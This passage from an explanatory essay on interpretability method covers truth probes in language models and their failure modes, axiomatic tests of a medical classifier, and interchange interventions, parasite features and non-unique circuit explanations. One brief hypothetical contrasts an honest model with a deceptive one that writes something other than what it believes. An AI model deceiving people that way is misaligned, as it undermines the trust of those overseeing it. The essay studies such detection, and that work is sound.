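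3. The second term is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0, because h is either 0 or 1.

The probe gets the best possible score, yet it outputs "Yes" for "Can dogs fly?" and "No" for "Is Paris in France?" The argument doesn't depend on animals, so it applies equally to any other feature.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities for a question with 1 minus their values reverses its answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats values near 0 and near 1 alike. The original formula did not, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it. With this correction, we can make any probe give whatever answers we like without changing its score.

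The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. A probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout.

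Farquhar and colleagues concede that the "Alice" probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than tracking the opinion itself. Distractions also had less effect on models trained to follow instructions.

Testing more of the probability axioms would exclude some of these false candidates. The animal feature gives 0 to "Paris is in France" and 1 to "Paris is in France and cats purr", although a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts. But even the full set of axioms would not exclude a signal for a character's beliefs. If Alice's beliefs are consistent, a signal that represents them obeys every axiom, and tracking what different people think can help a model predict text.

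### What truth probes do now

Researchers train recent truth probes on labelled statements and then test them on other kinds of statement. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction in Qwen3-32B using true and false statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, and their negations. On new statements, the AUC was 0.94 to 1.00 in each of 15 models.

Fine-tuning had taught some of these models one of several conflicting accounts of the world. Negating claims from a model's own account lowered the scores, and negating claims from the conflicting accounts raised them. This held in all 12 cases the researchers could test. It is stronger evidence about belief than accuracy is, because a signal for what is generally accepted should not differ between models in this way.

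Including negations in the training data matters a great deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on affirmative statements were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, so they consistently scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. An experimenter who chose an early layer would get excellent results on affirmative statements from a signal that breaks the negation rule.

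*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements. When the training data were comparisons of numbers and the test data were translations, this baseline was right 49% of the time and published probes from two models were both right 97% of the time, so wording can't explain the probes' accuracy. But when the training data contained only statements that one number was larger than another, and the test statements used "smaller", the two models' probes were right 7% and 55% of the time.

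Even a probe that passes these checks may work only on some topics. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones. The study concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness.

Labels bring back an auxiliary assumption, that the model believes what the researcher knows to be true. This is reasonable for the capital of France, but less so for disputed questions or subjects the model knows more about than the researcher. These are the cases where a belief probe would be most useful.

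### Four standards for a belief signal

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that no single test can identify a belief. They propose four standards that a signal can meet to varying degrees. For each standard, the last column of the table gives an example of something that could meet it without meeting the others.

| Standard | What it requires | What else could meet it |
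|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about facts the model should know | Whether most people accept the statement |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of statements, and survives rewording | Whether a consistent character believes the statement |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | How familiar the statement is |
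| Use | The model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to write | Nothing obvious, but the standard is hard to test |

Their earlier work shows why accuracy alone is too weak a requirement. When they retested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts, accuracy dropped to 40–60% on data that included negations. They also found that the negation rule alone was unreliable because too many other features satisfy it, which is the reason Farquhar and colleagues give.

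The accuracy standard seems to exclude a model with systematically false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that accuracy is only a starting point. Someone interpreting an unknown language must first assume that its speakers are right about obvious things, and can identify their mistakes later. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is much harder to check. The reply is convincing for models trained on ordinary text, but less so for a model deliberately trained on falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for such a model.

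Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four requirements. A model could represent truth one way for geography and another way for arithmetic, and use both well. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of them. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which makes the signal useful to researchers and could become easier to meet as methods improve. If a model fails this requirement, that is evidence that a single probe won't work across domains, but only weak evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

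A more basic objection is that belief may not require an internal signal at all. Decision theorists usually infer beliefs from choices. For example, someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside the model partly because a language model can't be paid and may not care about money. The experiments in the previous section weaken this argument a little, because large models have fairly consistent preferences, and the outcomes they prefer could serve as prizes. But promising a model an outcome it preferred did not improve its writing, so promised prizes might not reveal its beliefs either.

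The use standard is hard to test because the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth, but would write different things. Intervening on the signal can help.

Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave out any rule for updating. Philosophers agree less about such rules than about consistency at one time, and in 2024 researchers had no developed methods for comparing a probe's readings over time. Herrmann and Levinstein do suggest that an updating rule may be reasonable within a single conversation. The two-coin example would make a simple test. An experimenter could read the probe on "both coins landed heads" before the first toss and after each toss, then compare the average movement over the four possible sequences with 0.1875.

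### Axiomatic tests of a medical classifier

Andrew Caplin has since helped extend the axiomatic approach to machine learning. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) studied a neural network that gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. They tested whether the scores look as if they came from an agent that receives information, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best score.

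In a person, both the beliefs and the utilities are hidden. Here the experimenter sets the equivalent of utility, which is the loss function, a formula for the penalty on each score during training:

loss = −β log(score) if the patient has pneumonia, and −(1 − β) log(1 − score) if not

The weight β sets how heavily the formula penalizes missing a case. If the network's belief that a patient has pneumonia is γ, the score that minimizes its expected loss is

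βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ))

When β is 0.5, the best score equals the belief, but when β is 0.99, a belief of 0.1 should produce a score of 0.92. Anyone who read that score as a probability would badly misjudge the network's belief, but someone who knows β can calculate the belief from the score.

The first condition, loss calibration, requires that replacing every instance of one score with another never lowers the average loss. Suppose β is 0.5 and only 10% of the X-rays with a score of 0.9 show pneumonia. Changing all those scores to 0.1 would lower the loss, so the network would fail the condition. Caplin and colleagues prove that scores can come from a Bayesian agent of this kind if and only if they meet this condition.

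The other two conditions concern what the network learns when β changes. If it always learns as well as its capacity allows, then what it learns with one β should never give a lower loss under a second β than what it learns with the second. If some ways of learning also carry a hidden penalty, the network may not learn the information that gives the lowest loss, because the penalty for learning it is too large. Exchanging what networks trained with different values of β have learned leaves their total penalty unchanged, so no exchange should lower their total loss. For example, if an exchange would lower one network's loss by 1 and raise the other's by 0.5, the total loss would fall by 0.5, so at least one of the networks cannot have reached the best balance of loss and penalty.

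Caplin and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% had a pneumonia label. They trained the network 400 times for each weight and averaged the scores.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss calibration | Scores close to the predicted curves at every weight |
| Learning limited only by capacity | Rejected (p = 0.001) |
| Learning with hidden costs | Not rejected |

The first result was judged from graphs of grouped scores, so it shows a good approximation but is not a formal test. The second result is clear, though the effect is small. For a β of 0.9, the average loss was 0.03352 when the network was trained with that weight, and 0.03349 when it was trained with a β of 0.7 and its scores were then adjusted for 0.9. Training with the lower weight gave better information for every loss function tested.

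The third result is much weaker than the phrase "consistent with costly learning" suggests, because the data barely distinguish a pass from a narrow failure. Exchanging what the network learned at weights of 0.7 and 0.9 would raise one loss by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵ and lower the other by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵. The condition requires the total to rise, and it does, but by less than 1% of either amount. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the data, the condition held only 53% of the time. They point out that the test still had some power, since the condition would have failed if the weights had been matched with what the network learned in any other order.

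Unlike a probe, these tests use only the network's scores and the correct labels. Passing them shows that the network's predictions fit some set of beliefs, just as consistent purchases fit some value function. Caplin and colleagues note that a network that failed loss calibration could pass after one extra line of code that replaced its bad scores with better ones. That line would leave every activation inside the network unchanged.

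## Does a pass show that the network computes and uses the quantity?

Passing every comparison in the lottery protocol would show that a feature behaves like an RPE, but not that the network computes or uses the error. The network computes the error if some part of it takes in the reward and the expectation and produces the difference. It uses the error if its later steps depend on it. A thermometer hanging beside a thermostat can follow the room's temperature perfectly, but warming its bulb will not turn off the heating. Caplin and Dean's conditions concern only how the signal behaves, so claims about computation and use need other tests.

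### A probe that does the subtraction itself

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Suppose that a network's hidden state holds the reward received, R, along one direction and the expected reward, V, along another at right angles to it. If u and v are the two directions, each of length 1, the hidden state is

h = R u + V v + everything else

where everything else is at right angles to both. A probe with the weights u − v then gives

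(u − v)·h = R − V

which is the simplest form of RPE, so the probe's output meets A1 to A3. But the subtraction happens in the probe, and the network may contain nothing that combines R with V.

This could easily happen. After a prompt that mentions a 25% chance of winning and then a win, a language model needs both facts to continue the text sensibly. If it stores them along separate directions, training a probe on calculated prediction errors will produce weights close to u − v. Testing the probe on new prompts doesn't show whether the model computes the prediction error itself, because the model will encode R and V for those prompts too.

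A single neuron is better evidence than a probe, because the network itself computes the weighted sum that determines the neuron's activation. If a neuron passes, the network has computed something that behaves like a reward prediction error, at least on the prompts tested. A direction in the residual stream becomes part of the computation only if a later component reads along it. A unit in a sparse autoencoder has the same weakness as a probe, because the autoencoder computes the weighted sum rather than the network. Similarly, a slow measurement of dopamine can add up separate signals for reward and expectation.

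A neuron could pass even if it had no outgoing connections. To find out whether the network uses a feature, the experimenter has to change that feature.

### What deleting a feature shows

Suppose that two networks keep an estimate V of a lottery's value and revise it after each play, with a learning rate of 0.2. The error network takes the difference between the reward and the old estimate, and adds a fifth of it to the old estimate. The averaging network adds a fifth of the reward to four-fifths of the old estimate, and never takes a difference:

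error network: V + 0.2 × (R − V)

averaging network: 0.8 × V + 0.2 × R

The two formulas are equal, so the networks always give the same output. If both networks store R and V along separate directions, the probe passes in both.

The simplest intervention is to delete the feature by setting it to zero. For example, when a lottery with an old estimate of −2.5 pays 5, both networks output −1. If we set the averaging network's position along the probe's direction to zero, its stored reward, stored estimate and output all become 1.25, so the revised estimate is wrong. An experimenter who checked only whether performance had dropped would conclude that the network uses a prediction error, when the deletion had damaged the stored reward and estimate. Xu and colleagues' deletion of "value neurons" is similarly ambiguous, because many explanations could account for the ruined mathematical performance.

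Deletion can also miss a feature that the network uses, because another component may do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how the result depends on whether the experimenter puts a corrupted activation into a normal run or restores a normal activation in a corrupted run. If the output needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one repairs the output. An experimenter who tries only one of these tests can therefore overlook one of the two components.

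### Swapping a value and predicting the result

A more demanding test is to replace the feature's value with its value on another input and predict exactly how the output should change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines this swap, called an interchange intervention.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the theory behind it. The experimenter proposes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

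To test the error formula, we can use two plays. In the winning play, the reward is 5 and the old estimate is −2.5, so the prediction error is 7.5. In the losing play, the reward is −5 and the old estimate is 2.5, so the error is −7.5. We run the network on the winning play, but replace one value with the value from the losing play:

| Value taken from the losing play | Calculation | Predicted output |
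|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 | −1 |
| Reward | −2.5 + 0.2 × (−5 + 2.5) | −3 |
| Old estimate | 2.5 + 0.2 × (5 − 2.5) | 3 |
| Prediction error | −2.5 + 0.2 × (−7.5) | −4 |

The four predictions differ, so the swap can show whether a feature acts as the reward, the estimate or the error. If nothing later depends on the feature, the output will stay at −1.

The averaging network matches the first three rows but not the last. When we move its hidden state along the probe's direction until the difference is −7.5, the stored reward becomes −2.5 and the stored estimate becomes 5. The output is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 3.5 instead of the correct −4. The estimate rose, although a worse surprise should have lowered it.

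In practice, experimenters run many swaps and report the share that give the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the answers. The researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons until they rotated the hidden layer, which means describing the same activations along a new set of perpendicular directions.

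Geiger and colleagues also list three requirements for saying that something in a network represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A swap can show that the last two are both met. If we put the losing play's error into the winning play, the error network lowers its estimate as if the play had lost.

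### Axioms for a mechanistic interpretation

A swap test usually checks only the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed axioms that also check the steps in between. Here an interpretation is a readable program with the same number of steps as the network. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another set translates them back. The four axioms allow a disagreement rate of ε:

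- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps from the start, the program's state matches the network's translated state.
- Component equivalence: each step of the program gives the right next state when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing all the network's steps up to any point with the program's steps leaves the final output unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

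The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can build up. If each of 20 steps is wrong 1% of the time, the state after the last step may be wrong up to 20% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables. A shorter formula, "(A or B) and (B or not C)", can be true because making B true satisfies both clauses. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

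They concluded from its activations that the first layer groups the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons check whether particular assignments of true and false satisfy the formula, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can check them all.

They wrote two sets of rules for the 34 neurons. Under the simple rules, a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. Under the detailed rules, some assignments can also make a neuron less active.

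| Program run from the start through | Internal state wrong | Output changed by replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping into clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| The 34 neurons, detailed rules | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| The 34 neurons, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |

These figures are upper confidence limits, and the 0.004% limit corresponds to no errors on the test set. The simple rules preserved the output better than the detailed ones but described the neurons less accurately. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would have chosen the less accurate account of the network's internal states.

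The good results in the last column depend partly on how the program's answer is translated back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if it exceeded 0.5, but set it to 2 when they put the program's answer into the network. Without this boost, the replacement changed the network's output for 24.9% of formulas with the detailed rules and 13.5% with the simple ones. In the network itself, several moderately active neurons may have to combine to produce a yes, so "any active neuron is enough" is only a rough description.

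They also checked a published account of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The account passed with no errors when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values in one step to one decimal place, the states never matched. The result therefore depends on which differences the experimenter ignores.

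Palumbo and colleagues' axioms test whether a network approximately matches one specific program, whereas Caplin and Dean's state exact conditions that every version of the RPE theory must meet. To apply Palumbo's axioms to a lottery, a researcher would have to specify how much each prize is worth, how the network forms its expectation and how it combines the two. If that program failed, another version of the theory might still be right. If it passed, the result would be some evidence about the steps that produced the signal, which a pass on Caplin and Dean's test doesn't provide because a signal can pass whatever steps produced it.

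Palumbo and colleagues regard their four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they have no theorem like Caplin and Dean's establishing what a pass guarantees. A swap test that predicted only the direction of change would keep some of Caplin and Dean's generality. Swapping in a higher prediction error should raise the revised estimate, whatever the prizes are worth, but the averaging network fails even this weaker test.

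### When the mapping does the work

The averaging network failed the swap because we described its hidden state along perpendicular directions. We could instead describe it by R − V and V, which loses no information because adding them gives R. To swap the error while keeping V at −2.5, we would set R to −10. The averaging network would then output 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −4, as the error formula predicts, so the same network would pass.

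Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is far more general. If there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs always produce different hidden states
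- every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order
- the network solves the task.

Because each input has its own hidden state, the mapping can work like a lookup table, assigning each swap a hidden state that gives the required output. The mapping can then perform all of the algorithm's computation.

Their experiments suggest that flexible mappings can succeed even when the last assumption fails. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most flexible mapping gave the predicted output for more than 80% of swaps in an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" (the answer is "Juana"). On this task, a flexible mapping matched the proposed algorithm perfectly to untrained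 language models of every size tested. Perpendicular directions gave a near-perfect match only in a fully trained model, and the match improved as the model learned the task.

One algorithm for the object task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed at about 50% even with the flexible mapping. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that an experimenter can find it.

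An obvious response, allowing only simple mappings, assumes that networks store information simply, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The same argument arose over probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can learn the answer itself.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping works, however contrived, but they say that this alone may explain very little. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new cases. For example, if a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces uses the proposed algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this approach in their data, where a mapping trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with new names.

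I find this reply convincing for mappings that work like lookup tables, but it doesn't settle the lottery example. We can describe the averaging network by R − V and V for every reward and estimate, so testing new cases would never reveal a problem. A better test is to look for a component that receives only the difference. Such a component should not respond if we raise the stored reward and the stored estimate by the same amount. The error network has one. The averaging network does not, because its output rises by that amount and no earlier part of it computes the difference.

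### Spurious features with simple mappings

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the worry to linear mappings in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The swap succeeds even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

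They found such combinations, which they call parasite features, in real models. One was in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Researchers had proposed that the model stores whether to carry a one, but had not found this variable with rotations. A slightly more flexible linear mapping appeared to find it. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

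Swaps of this kind worked well, but deleting the two directions involved barely affected ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of directions. The carry signal could also be linked to changes other than 10, which would be odd if the model used it for carrying. Other parts of a network can make up for a deletion, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not normally use the feature. Experimenters should both swap and delete, because the swap showed that the feature could control the answer, while the deletion suggested that the model did not need it.

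An earlier dispute concerned a similar illusion, in which a swap joins a direction that has no effect on the output to one that is normally inactive. Defenders of swap tests replied that a real feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that their examples are harder to defend, because both directions can be active in normal use and they concern unrelated things. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but reward and expectation are less clearly so, because they are the two things a prediction error should combine.

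### Is there only one correct interpretation?

Several interpretations may pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate interpretation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

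Méloux and colleagues found that several parts of the network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and that each part had several valid interpretations. When they started instead from two proposed algorithms, both passed every swap, each in more than one place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents a variable.

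Larger networks have the same problem to varying degrees. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A lottery experiment would therefore work better with prompts on which the model's answers clearly follow the odds.

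The result can also depend on the researcher's choices, which is another reason to fix the method in advance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable in function.

Separately trained networks can also solve a task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that learned to track with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that passed more than 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Finding a prediction error in one network is therefore weak evidence that a separately trained copy has one.

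Caplin and Dean's representation is not unique either, but they can say exactly how it may vary, because only the order of the rewards is fixed. Méloux and colleagues had to find alternatives by checking every candidate, which is impossible in a large language model.

They suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, since it could be good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. The error formula and the averaging formula work equally well for predicting how a network will revise its estimate after a win. But only the error formula contains a prediction error, so the two are not equally good as evidence that the network computes one.
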